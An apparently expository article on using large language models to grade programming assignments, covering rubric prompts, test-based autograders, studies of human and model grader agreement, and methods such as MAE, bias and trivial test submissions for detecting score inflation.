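# Grading programming assignments with large language models: how marks and explanations go wrong, and how to check them

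## How a language model marks a student's program

In automatic grading, software decides, wholly or in part, what mark a student's program gets. Since about 2023, teachers have been trying large language models for this. These are the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which take in text and code and write text in reply. The teacher usually gives the model the task, the marking scheme and the student's code, and asks for a score with a few sentences to justify it. A *model grader* is a large language model prompted or trained to mark student work.

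An invented example shows the procedure at its smallest. Students have to write a Python function, `average(marks)`, that returns the mean of a list of numbers, and returns 0 if the list is empty. The marking scheme has three lines:

- correct mean for a list with numbers in it: 5 marks
- returns 0 for an empty list: 3 marks
- clear variable names: 2 marks

One student hands in this:

```python
def average(marks):
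    total = 0
    for m in marks:
        total = total + m
    return total / len(marks)
```

The model might return 10 out of 10, with the explanation: "The function adds up the marks and divides by how many there are. Because total starts at 0, an empty list gives 0. Variable names are clear." The second sentence is false. On an empty list, the last line divides zero by zero and Python stops with an error, so the right mark is 7. But the explanation reads well, and a teacher with two hundred to read could easily miss the mistake. Running `average([])` would reveal it.

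### Marking by running tests

Long before language models, teachers had *test-based autograders*, which run a submission against prepared tests and mark it by the results. Jack Hollingsworth of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described one in 1960 for the IBM 650 computer. According to *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)*, a 2021 blog post on his paper, the grader loaded the student's compiled program from punched cards, set up the input, ran the program and compared the output with an expected value. If the two differed, it stopped and punched a card with the error.

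The loop is much the same today. In *ICLF* (2026), a framework for student projects in Java, the teacher writes unit tests (short programs that call one piece of the student's code and check the result) and gives each a weight in the grade. The system runs the teacher's original tests in a controlled environment, so that students can't raise their grades by editing them. The teacher can also make one test depend on another, so that a speed test runs only after the program has given correct answers. Two tests would be enough for `average`, one with an ordinary list and one with an empty list. The submission above would pass the first and fail the second, as would every other submission with the same flaw.

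Tests mark consistently, but they have drawbacks, which Messer, Brown and colleagues (2023) describe in *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education*, a review of 121 papers from 2017 to 2021. A good set of tests takes considerable effort to write. It also works only if students follow a fixed structure, including the names of functions and the exact form of the output, which pushes teachers towards short, closed tasks. Open-ended projects, where students choose what to build, are nearly impossible to test this way. Tests also check only a program's output. Two thirds of the research in the review dealt only with correctness; one tool graded maintainability by itself, and none graded documentation by itself.

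Partial credit is another difficulty. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from a Java exam. The student had to read a file of cricket players into a list, for nine marks in nine steps. The line that creates the list was wrong because it tried to build an object from `List`, which in Java only describes what lists can do. The human graders took off one mark for it and gave 8 out of 9. But a program with that line does not compile, so no tests can run, and a grader that relies on tests alone would give zero.

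Anishka, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Play the Role of a Teaching Assistant*, tried a language model because they wanted to give partial credit. The 32 teaching assistants on their course gave marks for sound logic in programs that failed the tests, and the researchers wanted to know if ChatGPT could do the same. Others wanted better explanations or had too few people to do the marking. Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, describe a first-year engineering course with almost 600 notebooks (documents that mix code with written commentary) to mark each semester. Tutors differed in how they applied the marking scheme, and Qiu and colleagues write that unit tests "rarely explain why a solution fails". Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, say that marking one long exam in a large course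 takes hundreds of grader-hours.

### The early studies

The first studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as graders tested models that are now several generations old. In June 2023 Azaiz, Deckarm and Strickroth, in *AI-enhanced Auto-correction of Programming Exercises*, sent 49 Java submissions to GPT-3.5 three times each. The model correctly judged whether the program was right or wrong in 73% of the 147 replies, and some replies described errors that did not exist. Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI for Programming Education*, had two models and experienced human tutors give 25 faulty Python programs marks out of 100, and compared these with a human expert's marks. The average gap was 36.7 marks for ChatGPT, 23.5 for GPT-4 and 9.0 for the tutors. Anishka and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with teaching assistants on 6,783 submissions and advised against relying on it for grades.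 Azaiz (2024), in *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, found GPT-4 Turbo notably better on 55 submissions, although some of its replies called a program correct and then told the student to fix an error. In *The future of grading programming assignments in education* (2024), ChatGPT's grades correlated with the teacher's but were usually lower. Studies have since become larger. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, ran 18 models on 6,081 student answers. On a 570-student exam, marks from the best set-up that Habibullah and colleagues tried were closer to the average of two human graders' marks than the two graders' marks were to each other. The 2023 results are therefore a poor argument against a grader built today, but such a grader may still do badly, since results depend heavily on the model,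 the prompt and the exam.

### From prompt to gradebook

For each submission, software assembles a prompt, which is the text the model grader receives. The prompt normally contains the task in the wording the students had. It also contains the *rubric*, a list of criteria with the marks each is worth. Each line of the rubric is a *criterion*, which the grader should judge and mark separately.

Some rubrics are much more detailed than others. Anishka and colleagues' rubric for whether a program worked gave 2 marks if it was completely correct, 1 if partially correct and 0 if incorrect or empty. Abualkishik, Turaev and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT for Grading Programming Assignments*, split the marks equally between completeness and correctness, and described what a program at each of four levels looks like. Phung and colleagues divided 100 marks into five parts: 10 for having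 the right function with the right inputs and return type, 15 for speed, 15 for efficient memory use, 30 for correct results on general inputs, and 30 for correct results on edge cases (unusual inputs, such as the empty list above), with 10 off for each type of edge case that failed. The cricket rubric gives marks for single actions, such as one for opening the file and another for skipping its header row.

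Many prompts also include a *reference solution*, the teacher's own correct program, for comparison. Jukiewicz instead told the model to work out its own solution first, then compare the student's with it. He also listed the course modules in order and told the model not to deduct marks for anything from a later module. A teaching assistant would take this rule for granted, but a model can't tell which week of the course it is.

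The student's code is added to this material and may be the smaller part of the prompt. On the 570-student exam, where Habibullah and colleagues sent each question separately, a prompt was about 22,000 characters long, half to two thirds of which was reference material common to all students.

The model then judges the program by writing its reply a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the prompt and the reply so far. The mark is part of that text, and a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it followed from a careful pass through the criteria. Teachers can try to shape how the model works, as Jukiewicz did by asking for a solution first. Pathak and colleagues tried sending the whole rubric at once and also, at greater expense, checking one criterion at a time. In the whole-rubric version, they told the model to ignore syntax errors and judge only the logic, and they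 checked syntax separately with a compiler.

Many model graders read the code without running it. Habibullah and colleagues say of their own study, "Grading is static: nothing is executed." They add that nobody checked the models' verdicts that a program "does not run". How much this matters depends on the criterion. In the 2023 experiment by Phung and colleagues, GPT-4 was off by an average of 1.2 marks out of 10 on the format of the function, which is visible in the code. On edge cases it was off by 11.0 out of 30, while the human tutors, who could use a debugger, were off by 3.6. Today's models follow short programs much better than GPT-4 did, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the reason for it still applies. The `average` example contains the same kind of mistake, where every line looks fine and the fault appears only on one particular input. Some systems do run the code and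 pass test results to the model or set them beside its judgement, but this has its own problems.

The model returns a mark and, in most designs, an *explanation*, which is the text that justifies the mark (some authors call it the rationale). Habibullah and colleagues asked for a score, any bonus marks and a rationale. Jukiewicz asked for one of three labels, "correct", "almost correct" or "incorrect", with feedback in plain English. The checkpoint grader in *ITAS* (2026), a tutoring system for quantum computing, returns only pass or fail and the reasoning. Anishka and colleagues told the model to give no explanation, which shortens the output but leaves a student who disputes the mark with no reasoning to challenge.

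It is safer to treat the explanation as a second answer to the same question than as a record of how the model arrived at the mark. The *ITAS* grader's reply gives the verdict in its first field and the reasoning in its second. If the model fills them in that order, it decides pass or fail before it writes the justification, unless it did some reasoning beforehand that the reply leaves out.

The last step is to get the mark into the gradebook. Phung and colleagues had only 25 programs and could copy the marks out of the replies by hand, but a class of several hundred needs software, which in turn needs replies in a predictable form. Jukiewicz required JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, and turned the three labels into 1, 0.5 and 0 points. Qiu and colleagues' pipeline takes in files from the university's learning platform or a web upload, runs tests and quality checks, sends the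 work to the model, extracts and validates the scores, and writes separate reports for different readers. Some submissions don't need to reach the model. *ITAS* catches empty ones beforehand, which are very common because students click the button to check their progress before they have written any code.

### Practice feedback and marks that count

The same model, with nearly the same prompt, can be used for both formative and summative assessment. Formative assessment is meant to help students learn while the course is still running, and summative assessment judges what they have learned against a standard, almost always with a grade. Messer and colleagues found that teachers already treat tests differently for the two purposes. Students usually see all the tests for practice work but only some or none for graded work, so that they cannot write the expected answers into the program.

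For a model grader, practice feedback and final grading differ mostly in how much harm a mistake does. If practice feedback describes an error that does not exist, the student loses some time looking for it, and perhaps some confidence, but can try again. In a final exam, the same mistake lowers a mark on the student's transcript. *ITAS* uses one set of agents to help the student and a separate grader to decide whether a submission passes. That grader also rejects code that produces the right output without using the concept the exercise is meant to teach. Habibullah and colleagues, whose best graders did as well as human ones by their measure, still require human oversight of consequential grades. Evidence that students like a tool's feedback, or that its hints are mostly right, is therefore of little help to a teacher deciding whether to let it set grades.

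### What can go wrong

The `average` example shows *rubric leniency*, where the grader awards a criterion's marks to code that does not meet the criterion. *Score inflation* is the wider pattern of marks systematically above the human ones, either across the class or for weak work in particular. In an extreme case, a *trivial submission* (an empty file, unchanged starter code, a placeholder, or hard-coded output that does not attempt the task) receives marks. A grader can also mark more harshly than a teacher would, sometimes because of a *strictness instruction*, a sentence in the prompt on whether to mark harshly, fairly or leniently. In an *explanation-score mismatch*, the explanation implies a different mark from the one recorded. Some replies contain no usable mark, or give a mark such as 7.35 when the gradebook takes whole numbers.

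### Three ways to measure the gap

To find out whether a grader inflates, someone has to compare its marks with a *reference mark*, meaning the human mark for the same work, or the average of several. Suppose five students hand in programs and the marks out of 10 are these:

| Student | Reference mark | Model's mark | Model minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | +2 |
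| C | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 10 | 9 | −1 |

*Bias* is the average of the last column, including the signs: (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 5 = +1. A positive bias means over-marking. *Mean absolute error*, or MAE, is the average size of the gap, ignoring the signs: (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 1.4. Pearson's *correlation*, the common version, measures how closely the pairs of marks follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that they lie exactly on a rising line. The correlation here is 1 because the model's mark is always 4 plus half the reference mark.

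The model ranks the students in the same order as the human graders, so a study that reported only the correlation would make it look flawless. But if the pass mark is 5, the human graders fail A and B, while the model passes everyone.

Bias on its own can mislead too. If we subtract one mark from each of the model's marks, they become 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The bias falls to zero, but the MAE falls only to 1.2. Student A still has double the reference mark, and student E now has two marks fewer than the human graders gave. The model's generosity to the weakest students and harshness to the strongest cancel out in the average. The last column of the table shows this pattern when read from the weakest student to the strongest. A study with enough submissions can show it by averaging the gap separately for weak, middling and strong work.

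Real data can show this pattern. Anishka and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's marks with those of teaching assistants on three assignments. The correlation rose from 0.14 on the first to 0.46 on the second and 0.59 on the third, but the average gap between the marks also grew as a share of the total, from about 27% (5.35 out of 20) to 34% (5.47 out of 16) and 39% (3.94 out of 10).

A teacher judging a model grader should therefore ask for MAE and bias along with any correlation, and for the gap between the model's marks and the reference marks on the weakest submissions. All of these figures rely on the reference mark being correct, although two people who mark the same program often disagree.

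## Setting the human marks to compare against

The usual evidence for what mark a program deserves is a mark from a person, but people can disagree. If a model gives a program 8 out of 10, it is two marks too generous compared with a teacher who would give it 6, but exactly right compared with one who would give it 8. Anyone checking a model grader therefore needs to know the *human disagreement level*, which is the average gap between two people's marks for the same work.

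### How far human graders disagree

For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), Messer, Brown and colleagues paid 28 students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, to mark first-year Java projects. Most had never graded before, which is common among teaching assistants. They worked in seven groups of four, and every member of a group marked the same 40 projects, in two batches of 20 with a two-week gap. The task was open-ended, and small teams of students had extended a predator-prey simulation with species and features of their own choice. The graders used the course's rubric to give each project separate letter grades for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation, on a 14-step scale from F to A++.

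The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Alpha averaged 0.22 for correctness, 0.10 for code elegance, and about 0.05 each for readability and documentation. These figures probably understate how well the graders agreed, because about nine grades in ten were B− or better and alpha tends to be too low when grades bunch together. Gwet's AC2, which allows for bunching, averaged between 0.59 and 0.64, still below the minimum.

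Even in the most consistent group, one project received a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program did what the task required but opened three windows, one of which had no visible function. Two graders marked it down heavily for this, while the other two gave more weight to the features that worked. Graders disagreed most in the middle of the scale, where the rubric used phrases such as "some tasks are incomplete". They disagreed least on programs that did not compile or contained no student code.

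The second batch also secretly repeated one project from the first batch under a new number. Twenty-two of the 28 graders did not notice the duplicate, and only one of those 22 gave it the same four grades as before. Across all 28, the correctness grade moved by an average of 1.79 steps, where B+ to B− is two steps. The other three grades moved by averages of between 1.25 and 1.57 steps. In interviews afterwards, 24 graders said they had graded consistently. Each grader had only one duplicate, so the size of the shift is uncertain, and experienced graders with a point-by-point rubric might do better. But a mark from one person on one day is clearly a poor gold standard for work like this.

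Messer and colleagues call it "an unconvincing argument" that a model is good enough if its marks fall within the range of human ones, since this uses the weakness of human marking to set a low bar for software. The argument would also allow a careless department to approve almost any model. It is better to collect human marks that deserve more trust.

### Building the baseline

At least two people should mark each submission without seeing each other's marks or the model's, since a grader who has seen a mark may stay close to it. They should use the same rubric as the model and record a mark for each criterion, so that anyone checking a disagreement later can trace it to a particular criterion. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors independently marked all 1,200 answers to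 an exam on Linux commands, using a rubric revised over several terms in response to common student errors. The researchers sorted the questions into four levels of difficulty and found that models and instructors agreed less as difficulty rose. A baseline of only easy questions would therefore make a model look better than it is.

When two graders disagree, the simplest solution is to average their marks. They can also discuss the case, as in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), where two experts marked 65 answers separately, then reviewed every disagreement and settled on one mark. If one grader overlooked a line of code, discussion can remove the mistake, whereas averaging only halves it. The original marks are still needed to measure how much the graders disagreed before discussion. It would also be unfair to compare a model with one of the graders by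 how close each came to the agreed marks, since the grader helped to set them.

The choice of submissions also matters. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), a study of school essays, drew 500 essays per school year from pools of 3,774 to 6,532 and kept the proportion at each score the same as in the pool. A proportional sample works well for estimating the average error over a whole class, but it can contain very few weak submissions, which matter most for score inflation. With grades like those at King's College London, a proportional sample of 60 would contain about six below B−. A teacher could instead take 20 weak, 20 middling and 20 strong programs, then weight each group by its real share of the class when calculating the average error.

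To choose those groups, the teacher needs a rough indication of quality, such as test results or earlier coursework. The model's own marks are unsuitable because a weak program that the model over-marked would end up among the strong ones. Sorting by one grader's marks also biases the comparison. The programs with the lowest marks include some that the grader marked unusually harshly, so even a perfectly accurate model will seem to mark them too generously. With two graders, the teacher can easily avoid this by sorting by the first grader's marks and measuring the gap between the model's marks and the second grader's.

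Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples before a model replaces human judges. Smaller comparisons are common. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had two instructors separately mark five students' notebooks, each with 26 questions. The instructors differed by an average of 0.24 marks per question, and the model grader differed from each of them by 0.15. The researchers rightly decline to conclude from five students that the model is better. The instructors had also built the system, so they may have judged answers by the same standards it used.

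### Two exams marked twice

Habibullah and colleagues had far more material, from two practical exams in different courses at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, with two human marks for every submission. In the computer vision exam, students wrote programs to classify images and to label the regions in them. The other was an introductory machine learning exam. For each exam, the researchers ran well over a hundred *configurations*, each combining one model, one prompt version and one set of settings.

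| | Computer vision exam | Machine learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 570 | 1,038 |
| Total marks | 35 | about 65 |
| Human graders | 20, in 10 fixed pairs | 49, mostly in stable pairs |
| Configurations | 171 | 162 |
| Human disagreement level | 2.61 | 5.13 |
| Range across pairs | 0.85 to 3.55 | 1.90 to 10.36 (18 stable pairs) |
| Lowest model MAE, whole class | 1.64 | 3.40 |

The researchers tested four Gemini models from Google, two models from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and 17 open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. The standard prompt opened with "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant", which the researchers treat as neutral, and included the rubric and a reference solution. The software removed all printed results and plots from the notebooks, so the models received only the code and the students' written text.

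The human graders' marks differed by an average of 7.5% of the total on one exam and 7.9% on the other, but some pairs differed much more than others. In six of the ten computer vision pairs, one grader was consistently harsher than the other, and the two graders' marks for one paper differed by 24.1 out of 35. Some apparent disagreements on the machine learning exam were clerical. Nine papers had a real mark from one grader and a zero from the other because the system had stored missing marks as zeros. These zeros barely changed the average difference, but they raised the largest one from 41 marks to 51, so it is worth checking for them before comparing marks.

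Whether a model looks more or less accurate than a human grader can depend on which pair of graders it is compared with. On the computer vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the lowest error, 1.64. The two graders who agreed most closely differed by 0.85, and the model was off by 1.86 on their students, so its error looks about twice as large as a person's. In another pair, the graders differed by 3.45 and the model was off by only 1.02, so its error looks less than a third as large as a person's. A department that double-marks a sample should therefore spread the work over several pairs.

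With the neutral prompt, two other models also had errors below the human disagreement level on this exam: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 1.86 and GPT-5.5 at 2.43. The open-weights models ranged from 2.85 to 7.49. On the machine learning exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was best at 3.40, and eight other models, three of them open-weights, were also below 5.13. But a good result on one exam was a poor guide to the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was well above the human level on the first exam, at 4.10, and well below it on the second, at 3.47. Among the 17 open-weights models, errors on the two exams were uncorrelated. A teacher can't safely rely on a baseline or a choice of model from someone else's course.

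### A fairer comparison

Comparing 1.64 with 2.61 makes the model look better than it should. The model's error is the distance between its mark and the average of two graders' marks, while the human figure is the distance between one grader's mark and another's. If one grader is a little harsh on a paper and the other a little generous, their average is closer to the deserved mark than either grader's own mark, and so is easier to match.

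A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that each grader's mark is the deserved mark plus a random error, and that the errors are independent with variance (average squared error) v. The gap between two graders then has a variance of 2v, and the average of their marks has an error variance of v/2. If a model is as error-prone as one human, its gap from that average has a variance of v + v/2 = 1.5v. Typical gaps grow with the square root of the variance, so the model's MAE would be about √(1.5/2), or 87%, of the human disagreement level. On the computer vision exam, a model with that MAE, 2.26, would appear better than a human grader but be no more accurate. Even a model that always gave the deserved mark would have an MAE of about 1.3, because the human average would still contain errors.

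Habibullah and colleagues therefore use a second test, which treats the model as a third grader. For each student they calculate

d = ½(|AI − G1| + |AI − G2|) − |G1 − G2|

where AI is the model's mark, G1 and G2 are the two human marks, and the vertical bars mean the size of the gap without its sign. The first part is the model's average distance from the two people, and the second is their distance from each other.

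Suppose two graders give 28 and 24 and the model gives 27. The model is 1 mark from the first grader and 3 from the second, an average of 2. The graders are 4 apart, so d = 2 − 4 = −2, and the model is twice as close to the graders as they are to each other. This test is fairer than comparing the model with the graders' average of 26, which would put it only 1 mark out and make it look four times as close.

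One student's d means little, because any model mark from 24 to 28 would also have given −2, and d can't be negative when both graders give the same mark. If both give 26 and the model gives 27, for example, d is +1. The researchers therefore average d over all the students and calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which students sat the exam. If the whole range is below zero, the model disagrees with the human graders less than they disagree with each other. If the whole range is above zero, it disagrees with them more. If the range includes zero, the test hasn't shown a difference between the model and a human grader.

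These are the results on the computer vision exam:

| Model and prompt | MAE | Average d (95% interval) | Compared with a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, neutral | 1.64 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.36) | better |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, lenient | 1.79 | −0.37 (−0.56 to −0.18) | better |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, neutral | 1.86 | −0.37 (−0.55 to −0.18) | better |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, neutral, with extra reasoning | 2.05 | −0.19 (−0.39 to +0.01) | no clear difference |
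| GPT-5.5, lenient | 2.25 | −0.01 (−0.22 to +0.21) | no clear difference |
| GPT-5.5, neutral | 2.43 | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.41) | no clear difference |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, neutral | 3.34 | +1.03 (+0.77 to +1.29) | worse |
| Claude Opus 5, neutral | 3.54 | +1.13 (+0.88 to +1.37) | worse |

The first six all have an MAE below 2.61, but only three pass the fairer test. The rough calculation fits well, since the model whose average d is almost zero has an MAE of 2.25. On the machine learning exam, the researchers ran this test only on five small open-weights models, before and after extra training on the human marks from both exams. Before training, all five were worse than a human grader on both exams. After training, on students whose work they had not trained on, all five were better on the machine learning exam and four were better on the computer vision exam.

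Calderon and colleagues propose a closely related test. They leave out one human judge at a time and check whether the model or the absent judge is closer to the remaining ones. With two graders, leaving out each in turn and averaging the differences gives exactly the formula for d. Instead of averaging the differences, they count how often the model does at least as well as the absent judge. Their method also works with three or more graders, and with labels as well as numbers.

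### High correlations, different errors

Many studies have only one human mark per submission, so they can't run such a test, and often the most prominent figure is a correlation. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Grading Debugging Problems*, gave about 60 students' answers to five models through their free chat pages. The students had to find and fix the bugs in two Python programs, with one mark for each bug found and one for each bug fixed. There were 18 marks for the first program and 12 for the second. Each model marked every answer three times, and the researchers compared its average with the lead instructor's mark. All ten correlations were between 0.94 and 0.99. These are the results for the second program:

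| Model | Correlation | MAE (out of 12) | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.971 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.971 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0.958 | 1.14 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.955 | 1.06 | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0.940 | 0.96 | near 0 |

Claude and Gemini have the same correlation, but Claude's average error is 50% larger than Gemini's. ChatGPT has the lowest correlation and ties with Gemini for the smallest average error.

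The last column, which is not in the paper, shows why. Pang and colleagues report the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap) and the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how much they vary around their average. Subtracting the square of the second from the square of the first leaves the square of the average gap, or bias, which gives the bias's size but not its direction. Claude's error was almost entirely a steady shift of about 1.4 marks, probably downwards, since the researchers say the models tended to mark slightly low. A teacher who discovered the shift could remove most of it by adding a constant to every mark. ChatGPT's errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so adding a constant would not help. With only one instructor's marks, nobody can tell how much of the remaining scatter came from the instructor.

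A grader's marks can correlate strongly with staff marks and still differ from them by a lot. Hajizada and colleagues ran their grader on 171 old lab tests and compared its totals with the marks that staff had given at the time. On one test the correlation was 0.93, yet the average gap was 26.3 marks out of 130. On another, the correlation was 0.97 and the average gap was 4.3 marks out of 100.

### When the human marks are wrong

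A model that passes the paired test may still make the same mistakes as the human graders. Habibullah and colleagues describe their best graders as "more reliable, not more correct", because they have only the human marks to check against. Suppose two graders both overlook the crash on an empty list in the `average` function from the previous section. The reference mark is then 10, and their disagreement is zero. A model that also misses the crash agrees perfectly with the reference mark, while a model that spots it and gives 7 appears three marks too harsh.

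Several models giving the same mark is weak evidence that the mark is right. Jukiewicz found that the 18 models he tested agreed well with one another but only to a limited extent with the teachers.

For some criteria, running the code gives better evidence than anyone's opinion. For example, the result of running `average([])` should replace the human marks on the rubric line for handling an empty list before anyone calculates the model's bias. Readability and design have no such test, so a third person can re-mark the submissions where the model and the human markers differ most, without knowing which mark came from the model. If the third person often agrees with the model, the human marks need correcting before anyone uses them to show that the model is too generous.

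## Testing whether the grader marks too generously

A teacher can begin this test before anyone has marked any student work, because the right mark for some submissions is obvious. An empty file deserves 0, and the teacher's own solution deserves full marks. Later, the teacher can compare the grader's marks with human marks on weak work from real students.

### Five submissions with known marks

Take the `average` task from the first section, with 5 marks for a correct mean, 3 for returning 0 on an empty list and 2 for clear variable names. Suppose students start from a file that contains the line `def average(marks):` and the word `pass`, a Python placeholder that does nothing. Suppose also that the task sheet gives an example, in which the mean of 60, 70 and 80 is 70. The teacher could prepare these files:

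| Test submission | What the function does | Right mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | there is no function | 0 |
| Unchanged starter code | `pass` | 0 |
| Hard-coded output | `return 70` | 0 |
| Plausible but wrong program | checks for an empty list, then loops with `total = m` instead of `total = total + m` | 5 |
| Reference solution | the teacher's own program | 10 |

The plausible but wrong program earns 5 marks because it handles the empty list and has clear names. But its loop replaces the total each time instead of adding to it, so for 60, 70 and 80 it returns 26.7, a third of the last number. Including the reference solution helps catch a grader that marks too harshly, since one that gave nearly everyone 0 would do very well on the trivial files.

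Writing down the right marks in advance can also reveal a fault in the rubric. If the hard-coded line were `return 0` instead of `return 70`, the program would return 0 for an empty list and earn 3 marks. The grader could add 2 more for the clear variable name `marks`, even though the teacher wrote it. A grader that gives this file 5 out of 10 has followed the rubric, and a unit test for the empty list would award the same 3 marks. The teacher should decide what such a file deserves, and change the rubric if necessary, before concluding that the model marks too generously.

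The test files should go through the same model, prompt and settings as the students' work. A few trials without a failure are weak evidence that the grader is reliable. If a grader gives marks to one trivial submission in twenty, ten trials will show no failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 60 trials. The trials should use different tasks and different placeholders, because sending the same file again may add no information. On the computer vision exam from the previous section, Habibullah and colleagues ran Gemini Flash-Lite five times with its randomness turned off, and it gave every answer the same mark each time.

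### An experiment with an empty answer sheet

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested both ends of the marking scale on school exams by making two answer sheets, one empty and one containing the official answers. Lin called these sheets anchors. The 24 open-ended questions came from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, including mathematics, physics and Chinese but not programming. The graders were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations had also written six answer sheets of their own, and each configuration marked all eight sheets three times.

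The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings (24 questions, six configurations, three repeats), including those for six questions for which the examiners had published no marking criteria. Eight questions had no official answer, which left 288 gradings of official answers. These averaged 0.990 of full marks, and 285 of them were at least 0.9. The other three were zeros, and in each case the same configuration gave the same answer full marks on both other attempts. About one in a hundred gradings of an official answer therefore gave it zero, an error that a test for generosity alone would miss.

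This is good evidence that recent models recognise a blank answer, but weaker evidence about programming, where a trivial submission is often unchanged starter code. Starter code has a function name, a parameter and perhaps a helpful comment, all written by the teacher and relevant to the task. Lin's experiment also included very little weak work. The six model-written sheets averaged between 0.79 and 0.93 of full marks, so the results give almost no evidence of how the graders would treat an answer worth 20% or 40%. No human marked the answers either.

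### Rejecting empty work before it reaches the model

Several systems avoid the problem by using ordinary software to check for trivial work, as *ITAS* does for empty submissions. *JorGPT* (Cisneros-González, Gordo-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader for a first-year C course. The grader skips blank exercises, which also saves the cost of a request. As a backup, its prompt instructs the model that it need not respond if the student submitted nothing, and that it may give a score of 0 if the work deserves it.

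Lewis and Chen, in *How Effective Are LLM-Implemented Autograders for Programming Assignments Compared to Human Graders?*, screen more strictly. Their software first checks that the program compiles and runs, then that it is not an exact copy of the starter code. Only programs that pass both checks go to the model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model from Meta. A program that does not compile fails. This prevents generous marks for broken code, but it also rules out the kind of partial credit that human graders gave the cricket program in the first section, which had one faulty line.

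An exact comparison is easy to get past by accident. A student who adds a comment or a blank line to the starter code no longer has an exact copy, so it would be better to remove comments and spacing from both files before comparing them. What happens to near-trivial work after that depends on the scoring rule. Lewis and Chen ask the model whether the program meets each criterion, yes or no. For every yes, the model rates the quality of the work (*l*) and how much of the criterion it covers (*t*), each from 1 to 3. With *N* criteria, the score out of 100 is

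score = 100 × Σ(*l* + *t*) / 6*N*

where the sum covers only the criteria with a yes. The lowest possible ratings are 1 and 1, so a yes is always worth at least a third of the criterion's marks. If the model answers yes to everything and then rates all of it as poor and slight, the program still gets 33 out of 100. A teacher with a rule like this should check how readily the model says yes to starter code with one line added.

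Filters and exclusions also remove the submissions that would show how a model treats trivial work. Jukiewicz began with about 6,500 answers and dropped the unanswered ones, which left 6,081. Qiu and colleagues excluded zero scores from their comparison. On the exams that Habibullah and colleagues studied, a question that the student had not submitted counted as 0 for both the human graders and the models. These studies, though large, therefore don't show what mark a model would give an empty file. Trivial submissions are worth running twice, once through the whole system and once with the filter switched off, because the second run shows what to expect when near-trivial work gets past the filter.

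### Wrong code that looks right

A wrong program with tidy formatting and sensible comments is a harder test for the grader than an empty file. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models that judge whether code is correct respond to superficial changes, such as different variable names, comments and formatting, that don't affect what the program does. Across five programming languages, all the models tested could be influenced by such changes, some of which raised scores and some of which lowered them. This still happened when the models were asked to write test cases before scoring. The models are from 2025 or earlier and judged general correctness rather than applying a teacher's rubric, so the effect on a current grader could be smaller.

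A teacher can check whether presentation affects the marks by having the grader mark two copies of the plausible but wrong program, one with good comments and neat spacing and one with neither. The marks for readability may reasonably differ, but the marks for correct results should be the same. Students may also try to manipulate a grader deliberately, and Cisneros-González and colleagues designed their system to reduce that risk.

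Marking a program in small parts can hide a fault in the whole. Qiu and colleagues split one assignment's rubric into 24 modules, each with its own prompt and its own portion of the student's work. In their examples of feedback, a tutor complains that a program reports oil extraction with zero gas injected, and tells the student always to look at the results. The model's comment beside it praises a function for meeting "all the specified criteria". Both may be right, since the model's comment covers only one function. But if each part is marked this way, a program could get a high mark even though its final answer makes no sense. One of the plausible but wrong test programs should therefore produce a nonsensical result from parts that each look fine.

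### Bias by band of human mark

To see how the grader treats typical weak student work, the teacher needs the human marks from the previous section, because made-up submissions can't show this. The teacher sorts the student submissions into bands by mark, subtracts the human mark from the model's mark for each one, and plots the average difference in each band. As the previous section explains, the marks used for sorting should not be the same ones that are subtracted from the model's marks.

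If the model's marks rise roughly in a straight line with the human marks, then

model's mark = *a* + *s* × human mark

where *s* is the slope. When *s* is below 1, the model squeezes the marks together. It over-marks everyone below a crossover point at *a* / (1 − *s*), and under-marks everyone above it. In the five-student example in the first section, *a* was 4 and *s* was ½, so the crossover was at 8 out of 10.

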